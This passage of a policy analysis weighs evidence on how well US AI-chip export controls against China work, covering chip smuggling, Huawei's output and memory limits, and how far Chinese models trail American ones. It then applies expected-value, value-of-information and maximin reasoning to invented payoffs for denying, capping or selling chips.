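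The most detailed estimate so far is Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), published in April. It puts the total through the end of 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of all the compute inside China. The calculation approaches the same quantity from both ends of the trade:

- On the export side, it lists public allegations of diverted or missing chips, which come to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It discounts these for allegations that may be false, then scales up for smuggling that nobody detected. This gives a median of about 530,000.
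- On the Chinese side, it multiplies the number of black-market sellers by the number of chips each handles, then adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. This gives about 700,000.

The detection rate matters most, and it is mostly a guess. Its median of 25% draws partly on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. Before any discount for false allegations, 300,000 alleged chips would imply a total of 375,000 if journalists and prosecutors had detected 80% of the smuggling, and 3 million if they had detected 10%. Two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, account for about nine-tenths of the alleged chips, so the estimate is sensitive to what happened in each. The combined range looks more precise than either of the two estimates behind it, partly because Epoch AI averaged random draws from their distributions. Averaging reduces uncertainty a lot when errors are independent,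 but the same chips probably appear in both estimates, so the true range may be wider.

In December 2026, the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis published a higher figure. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reported that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power had ended up in China, based on private supply-chain data and trade statistics. Chinese customs record where a product was made, whereas Taiwanese customs record where it is going next, so a server made in Taiwan and shipped to China through Malaysia counts as trade between Taiwan and China only in the Chinese figures. China reports 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending. Many of these are ordinary servers that anyone may sell to China. But shipments from Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 a unit, which Nanos and colleagues consider too high for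 anything except AI servers.

SemiAnalysis gives no range for its figure of 1.5 gigawatts, which is hard to compare with estimates in H100-equivalents. The Supermicro case allows a rough conversion. Epoch AI counts the $2.5 billion of servers in that case as 141,000 H100-equivalents, and Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, calculates that they would have needed over 100 megawatts. At that ratio, 1.5 gigawatts is about 2 million H100-equivalents, above the top of the April range. Part of the difference arises because the SemiAnalysis figure includes most of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* gives a count of up to 1.5 million chips.

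### The Megaspeed investigation

Megaspeed, a cloud company registered in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, for at least $4.6 billion. It rented many of them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia, which was generally legal at the time. American officials suspect that it also shipped some to China. According to Grunewald, Nvidia audited the company in late 2025, at the government's request, and could find only about 86,000 of the chips. Nvidia told officials it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them said they didn't have Megaspeed's servers.

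The missing 50,000 chips may not have gone to China. Nvidia later said that it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, but it did not say how many chips the warehouses held. Megaspeed denies smuggling any. But Haslam (2026), in *Banned Nvidia Blackwell AI racks surface in China*, reported in late November that racks of Blackwells, the generation of chips after the H100, had turned up in a Chinese data centre linked to a former Megaspeed executive. American officials suspect that executive of spying for China.

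According to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, the Commerce Department reportedly paused its investigation after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS, and left a proposal to add Megaspeed to the Entity List pending for months. It listed the company on 23 November 2026, only after press reports had revealed a personal relationship between the executive and Nvidia's chief executive. Enforcement evidently depends on politics in Washington as well as on smugglers' skill, so past smuggling is a poor guide to future smuggling.

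Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half of China's AI compute. That is a serious leak, but it also means tighter enforcement could still have a large effect.

### Huawei's output, and the memory shortage

Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that Huawei would make 1.5 million AI chips that year, nearly twice as many as in 2025, and that Nvidia would make 5.9 million. The gap in computing power is far larger because Nvidia's chips are much faster. Huawei's chips would have as much computing power as 880,000 H100s, and Nvidia's as much as 23 million. Huawei's total is just under 4% of Nvidia's, and at most 6% at the edges of the estimate's confidence intervals.

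Earlier estimates were lower. According to the Hudson Institute, the Institute for Progress, a think tank that favours controls, expected Huawei to make 1% to 2% as much AI compute as the United States in 2026. An average of several forecasts by CNAS came to 390,000 H200-equivalents, according to *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips*. An H200 has the same TPP as an H100, so the September figure is more than double this. A factor of two is a big error for planning Huawei's production, but it barely changes the comparison with Nvidia.

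The tightest limit on Huawei is its supply of *high-bandwidth memory* (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed right beside the processor. An AI chip without enough HBM spends much of its time waiting for data. Only a few firms can make it well, and the United States restricts its sale to China. According to Epoch AI's breakdown of Huawei's 2026 output, half of the chips, 750,000, use a slower kind of memory that is easier to obtain. Another 430,000 use old stocks of Samsung memory or memory smuggled in 2025, 80,000 use other smuggled memory, and only about 240,000 use Chinese HBM. Much of the apparent substitution in 2026 therefore still depends on foreign parts, and the stockpile will run out this year.

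Chinese factories are expanding HBM production quickly. Nvidia had 73 times as much usable memory in 2026 as Huawei could get from Chinese suppliers, and that ratio is estimated to fall to 11 by 2028. But Nvidia is also getting more compute out of each gigabyte, and by 2028 it should get 9 times as much as Huawei does. Combining the two 2028 ratios, Huawei would still produce only about 1% as much compute as Nvidia if it had to rely on Chinese memory. If it also smuggled in ten times as much memory as China made, it would reach about 11%.

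Manufacturing yield, the share of chips that work, is another limit. SMIC makes Huawei's processors without extreme-ultraviolet equipment, and a single defect can ruin a *die*, the piece of silicon on which the circuits sit. In the simplest model, the yield is

Y = e^(−DA)

where *D* is the number of defects per square centimetre and *A* is the die's area. SemiAnalysis' *China AI and Semiconductors Rise* gives an early estimate for SMIC, from about 2023, of 0.14 defects per square centimetre, and about half that for TSMC. Huawei's main chip in 2025 had two dies of about 665 square millimetres. At 0.14 defects, 39% of such dies would work, against 63% at TSMC's rate. For its 2026 chip Huawei shrank the dies to about 400 square millimetres, which would raise SMIC's yield to 57%. The defect figure came from hearsay and SMIC has since changed its process, so these percentages show the mechanism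 better than the current yield. They do explain why Huawei would choose a smaller die even though it holds less circuitry. Its newest chip does about half as much 8-bit arithmetic as an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

McGuire concludes in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that Huawei can't catch Nvidia and that the controls should stay. The claim about Huawei is well supported for the next few years. It is stronger evidence about the effects of the controls on equipment and memory than about those on finished chips, because the equipment and memory controls hold back Chinese factories. A government could keep those controls while allowing more chip sales, or loosen them while allowing fewer.

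Huawei may not need to match Nvidia to take its customers. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026) reports a forecast that Huawei's AI chip revenue would rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's newest chip may equal a leading Nvidia chip in memory bandwidth per dollar, which matters more than arithmetic speed for some work.

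### How far Chinese models trail American ones

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, estimated in May 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the best Chinese model it had tested, was about eight months behind the American frontier. Its method comes from the statistics of school exams. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

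pᵢⱼ = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

CAISI found the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 sets of tests, then rescaled the abilities so that 200 extra points triple a model's odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 had about 12.5 times the odds (3^2.3). On a task that DeepSeek V4 would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed 93% of the time. The eight-month figure is the age of GPT-5, the American model that DeepSeek V4 most resembled.

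DeepSeek's own results suggest a gap of two months, but the company chose tests on which its model did well. On one set of competition mathematics problems, DeepSeek V4 scored 97% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%, but on a private software test they scored 44% and 78%. CAISI picked its tests before it saw the results and included questions that developers couldn't have trained on, so its estimate deserves more weight. CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* notes that DeepSeek put itself three to six months behind in its technical paper.

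Later estimates don't agree on whether the gap is growing. In July 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute estimated that the best *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and which are mostly Chinese, were four to seven months behind on hacking tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025 (*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). In November, Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) described a lag of up to nine months. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported that the performance difference had shrunk to around 3%, the lowest on record. Such percentages can mislead, because two models that both score close to 100% on an old test will seem nearly equal even if one does much better on a new test.

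Measuring the gap in months can also be misleading, because an eight-month gap means a bigger difference in ability if American progress speeds up. CFR suggests that progress may already be speeding up, as American firms use AI to develop their next models.

Strong Chinese models show that Chinese engineers are good and that China has enough compute to train models within a year of the frontier, but not that developers can manage with few chips. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* reports that DeepSeek's parent, the investment firm High-Flyer, spent roughly $180 million on two data centres. Only four other Chinese companies had that many chips at the time, all large technology firms.

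A strong Chinese model does not prove that Huawei can replace Nvidia. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reports that using Huawei chips delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model, and that DeepSeek still answered most requests on Western hardware. In November 2026 researchers found traces of restricted Blackwell chips in Chinese models, according to Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026). Chinese developers may also have learned from American models by *distillation*, training one model on another's answers. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that smuggled chips and distillation give China abilities borrowed from the United States, and that it matters how far behind China would be without them.

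### What the controls have cost American firms

The clearest cost of the controls is the charge of more than $5 billion that Nvidia took on the H20 in 2025 (Brookings, *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire*, 2025). Future sales were worth more than that charge. By Epoch AI's count, China had bought almost $18 billion of H20s between the chip's introduction in 2024 and the ban.

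Smaller suppliers have lost business as well. *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani and colleagues, 2024), a New York Fed staff report, found that American companies lost a combined $130 billion in market value, relative to the overall market, when Washington restricted sales to their Chinese customers. Their profits, bank borrowing and employment declined. Many also dropped Chinese customers that the rules didn't cover, and the study found no sign that they made up for this by moving their trade to friendly countries. The study covers export controls in general, including many unrelated to AI, so the $130 billion is not an estimate of what the chip rules cost.

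Demand elsewhere has more than made up for Nvidia's lost sales in China. Epoch AI puts the company's output at 4.5 million chips in 2025 and 5.9 million in 2026, and Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the amount of AI compute added worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Nvidia therefore probably isn't cutting research for lack of money. Its long-term loss could be larger if Chinese programmers get used to Huawei's software and never return. Smuggling also makes the loss harder to estimate, because chips that reach China through Malaysia are still Nvidia sales.

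### The missing comparison

Nobody can observe what would have happened without the controls, so every estimate of their effect on the lag depends on a guess about the last term here:

effect = observed lag − lag without controls

People who accept the same test results can disagree about whether the controls increased the US lead. Suppose the tests show that Chinese models trail US models by eight months. Someone who thinks the lag would have been two months without the controls will conclude that they added six. Someone who thinks that scarcity forced Chinese engineers to become more efficient might put the lag without controls at ten months, and conclude that the controls shortened it by two.

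Critics of the controls can cite Kimi K3, a model that the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. DW reports that the model unsettled financial markets and that China was once up to five years behind. DW also describes how Chinese firms that couldn't get the best chips turned to open models built on "good enough" technology. On this account, the controls failed to stop China and led its firms to make cheap products that spread easily.

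Supporters of the controls can point to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), in which Kimi K3 scored 32.2% and the top American models averaged 76.2%, as Shen (2026) reports in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. They can add that Kimi K3's developer, Moonshot, rents banned Nvidia servers inside China, according to Chinese financing filings that Grunewald cites and Moonshot disputes. If the filings are right, even one of China's best developers still wants American chips badly enough to use smuggled ones, though critics will answer that the controls did not stop Moonshot from getting them.

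A model as strong as Kimi K3 was fairly likely to appear whether or not the controls substantially slow China down, so its release is weak evidence for either side. To illustrate with invented percentages, suppose an official is 50% confident that the controls substantially slow China down, and thinks a model this strong had a 60% chance of appearing if they do and a 70% chance if they don't. Seeing the model should lower the official's confidence only to 46% (0.6 ÷ 1.3). Now suppose a Chinese company trains an equally strong model entirely on Chinese chips with Chinese memory. If the official gave this a 5% chance with effective controls and a 25% chance with ineffective ones, confidence should fall from 50% to 17%. Learning which chips a model was trained on can therefore be more informative than another benchmark score.

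Sudden changes in the rules partly make up for the missing comparison. During the H20 ban, from April to July 2025, smugglers reportedly brought more than $1 billion of AI chips into China, and Epoch AI thinks that tighter rules increased the incentive to smuggle. But Blackwell chips were becoming widely available in the same months, and buyers wanted them more than they had wanted H20s, so some of the smuggling would have happened without the ban.

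### Whether the controls backfire

Brookings argued in August 2025 that denying China chips would weaken American leadership. Like ITIF, it pointed to the extra money that the controls bring Huawei, but it also considered markets outside China. Huawei sells phones, laptops and other devices in Latin America, the Middle East and Africa. Data centres there will buy American chips as long as those are much better. Once Huawei's are nearly as good, companies that already use its devices will have a reason to buy everything from Huawei. Brookings therefore wanted Washington to allow sales of highly capable chips to China, though not the best ones.

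The usual reply is that Beijing was already trying to replace American technology. It set up a national investment fund for chipmakers in 2014 and made chips a priority of its *Made in China 2025* plan the following year. King's College London's *Will China win the AI race?* traces China's AI strategy to a 2017 plan to lead the world by 2030. On this view, withholding American chips has little downside if China was going to build its own anyway.

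The reply is right about Beijing's intentions, but a government can want self-sufficiency for years while its companies put little effort into it and keep buying the better foreign product. The controls removed that option. Washington was also applying pressure before 2022, having put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019. Earlier plans don't settle how much *extra* capacity the chip controls have caused, which is what the two sides need to know.

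The memory shortage is stronger evidence against a quick backfire. In 2026 Huawei could sell more chips than it could make, so extra demand from companies that couldn't buy Nvidia's would have done little to raise its output that year. Revenue from that demand could still pay for factories that open in 2028 or later. Selling American chips to China might not prevent this, because Beijing has shown that it will limit purchases to protect its own industry. The Institute for Progress (IFP) raises the possibility that Beijing does so partly to bargain for more powerful chips. The Cipher Brief mentions critics' fear that conditional sales would lead American companies to finance the AI that replaces them.

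Rhodium Group published projections on 2 December 2026 that show how large a backfire would have to be. They compare the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms, under two policies and two rates of growth in Chinese chipmaking:

| Ratio of American to Chinese compute in 2030 | Chinese chipmaking grows slowly | Chinese chipmaking grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
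| Washington sells access through American cloud companies | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Washington enforces strict controls on chips, smuggling and renting | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

Strict controls leave the United States further ahead in both columns. In 2027 they would give it a lead of 12 to 1 instead of about 6 to 1. The benefit disappears by 2030 only if the strict controls themselves move China from the slow column to the fast one, because the ratio is then 5 to 1 under either policy. That is an extreme version of the backfire argument, and nothing in the evidence from memory and yields suggests that chip controls alone could have so large an effect by then. A smaller backfire that cancels part of the benefit is quite plausible. The table covers only compute, not American firms' sales.

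The best current estimates for each link are as follows.

| Link | Best estimate | Range | What would narrow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute in China | About 10% of the world's AI compute acquired since 2022 (Epoch AI, October 2026) | No published range for the share; 1.8 to 4.8 million H100-equivalents including rented chips (ChinaTalk) | Reports from cloud companies on who rents their chips |
| Diversion | 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025 (Epoch AI, April 2026) | 290,000 to 1.6 million; perhaps 2 million by late 2026 on SemiAnalysis data | Chips that report their location; a published count of Megaspeed's chips |
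| Substitution | 880,000 H100-equivalents from Huawei in 2026, under 4% of Nvidia's output (Epoch AI, September 2026) | Up to 6% of Nvidia's output; earlier forecasts were about half as high | Data on Chinese HBM production and SMIC's yields; teardowns of new chips |
| Lag of Chinese models | About 8 months (CAISI, May 2026) | 2 to 9 months, depending on the tests | Private tests of every major release; evidence of which chips trained it |
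| Effect of the controls on that lag | None that both sides accept | From a longer lag to a shorter one | A leading model trained wholly on Chinese chips, or repeated failures to train one |
| Cost to American firms | More than $5 billion charged on the H20 in 2025 | Long-term losses unknown | Suppliers' sales and research budgets, compared with those of similar firms not affected |
| Effect on American security | None | Unknown | Evidence of how the Chinese armed forces use AI, and how much compute limits them |

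## Expected value when the probabilities are disputed

The most familiar way to choose under uncertainty is to weight each possible outcome by its probability and pick the policy with the best average. People can't agree on the probabilities for chip controls, but they can still use this method to find out how much their estimates must differ before the choice of policy changes.

### A decision table for chip sales

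The example below reduces the dispute to two questions: whether AI progress will be fast or slow, and whether China will find American chips hard or easy to replace. The answers combine into four futures. The government has three policy options: *Deny* (refuse all advanced chips), *Cap* (sell older chips in limited numbers) and *Sell* (sell freely). Each number is an invented *payoff*, a score for how good the outcome is for the American government, considering security, trade and everything else.

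| Policy | Future 1: fast progress, hard to replace | Future 2: fast progress, easy to replace | Future 3: slow progress, hard to replace | Future 4: slow progress, easy to replace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deny | 40 | 35 | 50 | 35 |
| Cap | 20 | 45 | 65 | 65 |
| Sell | 0 | 50 | 60 | 90 |

Deny scores about the same in every future, because it preserves a lead if China can't replace the chips but always costs American firms their sales. Cap does well when progress is slow, since older chips earn money and do little military harm, but in future 1 even older chips help China when that help is most harmful. Sell scores 0 in future 1, where Washington lets China buy chips it could not have made, and 90 in future 4, where controls would have achieved nothing and American firms keep the market.

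Jake Sullivan, who was National Security Adviser when the controls began, and Tal Feldman use a similar grid in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Their grid has eight possible worlds, based on three questions: whether AI will reach superintelligence or plateau, whether breakthroughs will be easy to copy, and whether China is really racing for the frontier. The second question is broader than the one about chips, because a rival can also catch up by stealing a model or distilling one.

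### Averages and break-even odds

The *expected value* of a policy is its average payoff, with each future weighted by its probability:

EV = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + p₃x₃ + p₄x₄

Here p₁ is the probability of future 1, x₁ is the policy's payoff in it, and so on. If all four futures are equally likely, Deny scores 40, Cap 48.75 and Sell 50, so Sell ranks first by a small margin.

The result of assigning equal odds depends on how the analyst lists the futures, so equal odds are not a neutral choice even for someone who knows nothing. Suppose the analyst splits future 4 into two versions, one with a trade war and one without, and gives both the same payoffs as before. With five equally likely futures, Sell scores 58 and Cap scores 52. The gap between them has grown from 1.25 points to 6 without any new information.

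A better approach is to leave the most disputed probability open. Let *p* be the probability of future 1, and split the rest equally among the other three. The expected values are then

- Deny: 40*p* + 40(1 − *p*) = 40
- Cap: 20*p* + 58.3(1 − *p*)
- Sell: 0*p* + 66.7(1 − *p*)

Deny scores 40 whatever *p* is, because its payoff in future 1 and its average payoff in the other three futures are both 40. Cap and Sell both score lower as future 1 becomes more likely, and Sell's score falls faster. Sell is best if *p* is below about 29%, Cap from 29% to 48%, and Deny above 48%. These two thresholds are the *break-even probabilities*.

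Break-even probabilities are more useful than a single forecast, partly because people can agree on them without agreeing on *p*. Two officials who put the probability of future 1 at 5% and 25% should both choose Sell if they accept the payoffs. Officials at 25% and 35% are closer together but disagree about policy, because the break-even probability lies between their estimates. Officials also need only judge whether the probability is above or below a threshold, which is much easier than naming an exact figure.

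Forecasts also go out of date quickly. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, which regularly forecasts AI progress, reported that one member's median date for fully automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid 2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that their timelines had hardly changed. In November the group shortened them sharply. An official who had based a policy on any one of these forecasts would have had to start again, whereas one who knew the thresholds could check whether the new forecast crossed one.

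Planning only for the most likely future can give a worse answer than comparing expected values. If future 1 has a 40% chance and the others 20% each, an official who plans only for future 1 will choose Deny, which has an expected score of 40. Cap's expected score is 43 because it does much better across the other futures. Sullivan and Feldman want officials to start from a base case, the world they think most likely, and then hedge against the worlds in which the country is most exposed.

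The calculation so far treats the odds as independent of the policy, but a ban may itself push China to replace American chips. Expected value can allow for this by using different probabilities for each policy. Suppose Deny raises the chance that chips are easy to replace from 50% to 60%, with fast and slow progress still equally likely. Deny's score then falls only slightly, from 40 to 39, because Deny never scores very high in this table.

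### What better information is worth

Suppose a perfectly reliable source could tell the government which future was coming before it chose a policy. The government would choose Deny in future 1 (40), Sell in future 2 (50), Cap in future 3 (65) and Sell in future 4 (90). If the four futures are equally likely, the average score is 61.25. The best the government can do without the source is 50, so the *value of perfect information* is 11.25 points. Intelligence and monitoring on these questions cannot be worth more than that. The value is also nine times the 1.25 points that separate Sell from Cap, so the government could gain more from better information than from arguing over which of the two to adopt.

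Real sources resolve only part of the uncertainty. A source that revealed only whether AI progress would be fast would be worth 6.25 points, because the government would choose Deny if progress would be fast (for an average payoff of 37.5) and Sell if not (for an average of 75). One that revealed only whether China could replace the chips would be worth 7.5 points. On these payoffs, intelligence on Chinese memory factories is worth slightly more than a forecast of superintelligence, though the public debate is mostly about the forecast.

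Errors greatly reduce these values. If the source on AI progress is right only 80% of the time, its value falls from 6.25 points to 2. After a report of fast progress, the government now chooses Cap instead of Deny, because there is a one-in-five chance that the report is wrong.

Information is valuable only if it could change the decision. When *p* is 5%, even perfect information is worth just 3.6 points, because Sell is nearly always the right choice. When *p* is 48%, near the threshold between Cap and Deny, it is worth 14.8 points. Monitoring is therefore most useful when officials' estimate of *p* is close to a threshold.

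Sullivan and Feldman want intelligence agencies to track the pace of AI progress, the speed of imitation and Chinese investment, and to update the odds of each world as they learn more. Some of the best evidence is inside private companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines whether AI is speeding up AI research at one leading developer, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. A government that could require access to such evidence could learn more from it than from spending more on public forecasts. Public evidence may also become less useful, because Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

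### The argument from timelines

The most common argument about chip controls is roughly that Washington should restrict chips if powerful AI is near and sell them if it is far off. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) set out a careful version in March 2025, in *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*. It runs as follows:

1. Transformative AI will arrive either within two or three years or after ten or more.
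2. If it arrives soon, China will still depend on foreign chips. Denying them will limit how much AI China can run, even if it copies the best models.
3. If it arrives late, China will have built its own chip industry by then. The controls will have cost American firms revenue and sped up that industry's growth.
4. The best policy therefore depends mainly on when transformative AI arrives.

ICLE does not say which timeline is right. It recommends flexible controls and points out that cutting China off from Taiwan's chip factories gives Beijing less to lose from a war over the island, a drawback that the payoffs above leave out.

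The second step is why the controls might matter even if China steals or imitates American models. China would still need many chips to run a stolen model for millions of users or thousands of automated researchers. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, whom ICLE quotes, similarly argues that economic and military growth comes from using a model widely rather than from training it.

This version is weak because it ties the two questions together. It assumes that chips are hard to replace if AI arrives soon and easy to replace if it arrives late, which rules out futures 2 and 3. Sell is then best when future 1 has less than a 56% chance, Deny is best above 60%, and Cap is best only in between. People who consider only the two extreme timelines will therefore think a compromise is pointless, even if they would favour one after considering all four futures. The dates between those extremes matter in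 practice. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, whom ICLE also quotes, guessed 2030 or a little later, which is too late for ICLE's short timeline and too early for its long one.

Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026), published in February 2026, takes a side:

1. The strictest controls make sense only if superintelligence is close and needs the best American chips, because a delay of a few years could then give the United States a permanent advantage.
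2. AI progress has levelled off, with modest gains on some tests and no dramatic breakthroughs.
3. Chinese companies build strong models anyway, and some use only Chinese chips.
4. The controls shut American suppliers out of the top of the world's largest chip market and let Chinese chips take their place.
5. Washington is therefore right to loosen the controls.

Brookings defends a policy much closer to Cap than to Sell. The government had limited H200 exports to China to 50% of the amount sold to American customers, required checks on buyers, and charged a fee of 25% of the price.

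The claim that progress has levelled off can no longer be defended. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) dates the faster period from October 2025 to October 2026, so Brookings published its article in the middle of it. The size of the speed-up is uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the tests, and 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. But even the lowest figure means that progress sped up.

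METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to AI itself. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) treat this as their most important new evidence in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project's November forecast. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of an AI-driven speed-up this large by November. They all now think AI will probably surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Others remain unconvinced, and Mowshowitz (2026) devotes a section to the sceptics in *Quickly, There's No Time*, a survey of reactions to METR's findings.

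Only the substitution part of the Brookings argument still holds. If China can easily replace American chips, withholding them achieves little even if superintelligence is a year away. The next table uses the same invented payoffs to give break-even values for the probability that chips are hard to replace.

| Belief about AI progress | Sell is best | Cap is best | Deny is best |
|---|---|---|---|
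| Certainly slow | Below 83% | Above 83% | Never |
| Equally likely to be fast or slow | Below 55% | 55% to 89% | Above 89% |
| Certainly fast | Below 20% | 20% to 33% | Above 33% |

Someone who gives fast progress even odds needs to be 89% confident that the chips are hard to replace before choosing Deny, while someone certain of fast progress needs to be only 33% confident. But news about AI progress can't settle the choice alone, because even someone certain of fast progress should choose Sell if there is more than an 80% chance that China can replace the chips easily.

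Brookings' best evidence for easy substitution is GLM-5, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu that reportedly relies entirely on Chinese chips and codes about as well as American tools. That suggests Chinese chips are good enough to produce a strong model, but not that China can make enough of them. Huawei's expected 2026 output has under 4% of the computing power of Nvidia's, and much of it depends on foreign memory. If the critical period is 2027, factories that open in 2029 will be too late to help. A faster timeline therefore strengthens the case for Deny by raising the stakes and leaving China less time to replace the chips. The evidence on substitution favours restriction for the next year or two but is much weaker for the 2030s, and the argument for selling could recover if the November forecasts prove wrong.

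There is a further complication. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the recent acceleration, which might suggest that chips matter less than they did. But researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra uses a simple model in which research labour and compute for experiments matter equally, so that

pace of discovery ∝ √(labour × experimental compute)

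If the pace of research is proportional to the square root of labour times compute, a company needs four to nine times the labour to work two to three times as fast with the same compute. AI can now help supply that labour. A rival with equal labour and a fifth of the compute would work at 45% of the company's pace (√0.2). If the rival's labour is also AI running on chips, and it has a fifth as much of that too, its pace falls to 20%. Automated research could therefore make a chip shortage more damaging, though espionage might undo some of the effect. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the training recipe for an AI that automates research, and perhaps the model itself.

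### Short timelines as a reason to sell

Some people who expect superintelligence soon draw the opposite conclusion, that its nearness strengthens the case for easing chip controls. They think the main danger is an AI that nobody can control, and that the United States and China will both build one if they keep racing. In their view, only a joint slowdown would prevent this, and China is unlikely to accept one that leaves it permanently behind. They argue that chip controls make Chinese leaders more suspicious and widen the American lead, and that a wider lead is harder for the United States to give up.

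Lifland and colleagues also want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, so the disagreement is partly about how to get one. Singer (2026), in *The U.S. and China Don't Need an AI Grand Bargain*, describes an American debate stuck between people who want full treaties and people who think China will make concessions only if it is desperate. The second group should want to keep the controls because they put pressure on China. Singer thinks a grand bargain may be too ambitious but that the two countries can cooperate without one. In Sullivan and Feldman's most dangerous world, they would tighten controls as far as they can be enforced, and they also consider mutual restraint a plausible, though fragile, option.

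The payoffs above leave out the possibility of a deal. Suppose that a successful joint slowdown in future 1 would be worth 100 points under any policy, and that Deny leaves a 10% chance of one. Deny's payoff in that future rises from 40 to 46 (0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 100). Sell is worth 0 without a deal, so it does better than Deny only if it raises the chance of a deal above 46%. Chip sales are unlikely to raise it that far, because lifting the controls would not by itself restore the trust they damaged. A promise to lift them in return for verified limits seems more likely to produce a deal than lifting them first. The possibility of a deal still matters to the argument for controls, because "AI is coming soon" supports restriction only for someone who already believes that winning the race is safer than stopping it.

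### One number for many opinions

A serious objection to expected value is that it can hide disagreement inside one number. Suppose one adviser puts the chance of future 1 at 10% and another puts it at 60%. The first should choose Sell and the second Deny. An analyst who averages their views gets 35% and recommends Cap, which neither adviser would choose. Cap may be a fair compromise, since both rank it second. But a minister who sees only the 35% can't tell that the advisers are 50 points apart, or that finding out which of them is right would be very valuable. The minister also can't distinguish this 35% from one based on good evidence. Similarly, a player who simply gives black a one-in-three chance in Ellsberg's urn loses sight of how uncertain the true proportion is.

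Bayesians, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief to be revised as evidence comes in, reply that nobody can avoid using them. Given these payoffs and an equal split among the other futures, a government that chooses Deny is acting as if future 1 had at least a 48% chance, even if nobody has written that figure down. ICLE similarly says that export decisions "reflect implicit forecasts" and urges officials to state them openly. Other people can check a forecast against events only if it is stated. The remedy for a misleading average is to publish the advisers' separate estimates along with the break-even probabilities.

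This is a good argument for writing the odds down, but a choice is weaker evidence of them than Bayesians sometimes suggest. A government that puts future 1 at only 20% could still sensibly choose Deny if it valued the outcome there at below −33 under Cap and below −67 under Sell, instead of 20 and 0. Someone who sees only the decision can't tell whether officials think the danger is likely, or unlikely but catastrophic. Washington stopped H20 sales in April 2025 and promised in July to allow them again, and a lower estimate of the danger or a change in what it wanted would explain the reversal equally well.

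An official can act as if *p* were above 48% without having a reason to believe it. One who can only place *p* between 10% and 60% can choose Deny, Cap or Sell and defend the choice with a number from that range. Expected value gives no further help unless the official can narrow the range, which is why some theorists use rules based on the worst outcome, regret or robustness instead.

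## Precaution and planning for the worst case

Officials who can't agree on the odds can leave them out and compare how badly each policy might turn out. This usually favours tight controls, but the result depends heavily on which disasters officials consider, so the method may not avoid the dispute over forecasts.

### Choosing by the worst outcome

Under *maximin*, the simplest rule of this kind, a government chooses the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. The statistician Abraham Wald developed the rule in the 1940s, and using it requires no probabilities. In the decision table for chip sales, the lowest payoff is 35 for Deny, 20 for Cap and 0 for Sell, so a government that follows maximin chooses Deny.

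Maximin needs no probabilities because it compares only the lowest payoff of each option and ignores the rest of the table. The government would still choose Deny if Sell's payoff in future 4 were 9,000 instead of 90, or if future 1 (fast progress, with chips hard to replace) had one chance in a million. But if officials removed future 1 from the table as too far-fetched, the lowest payoffs would be 35 for Deny, 45 for Cap and 50 for Sell, and maximin would lead them to sell freely. Officials who disagree about probabilities would therefore still disagree about which futures to include.

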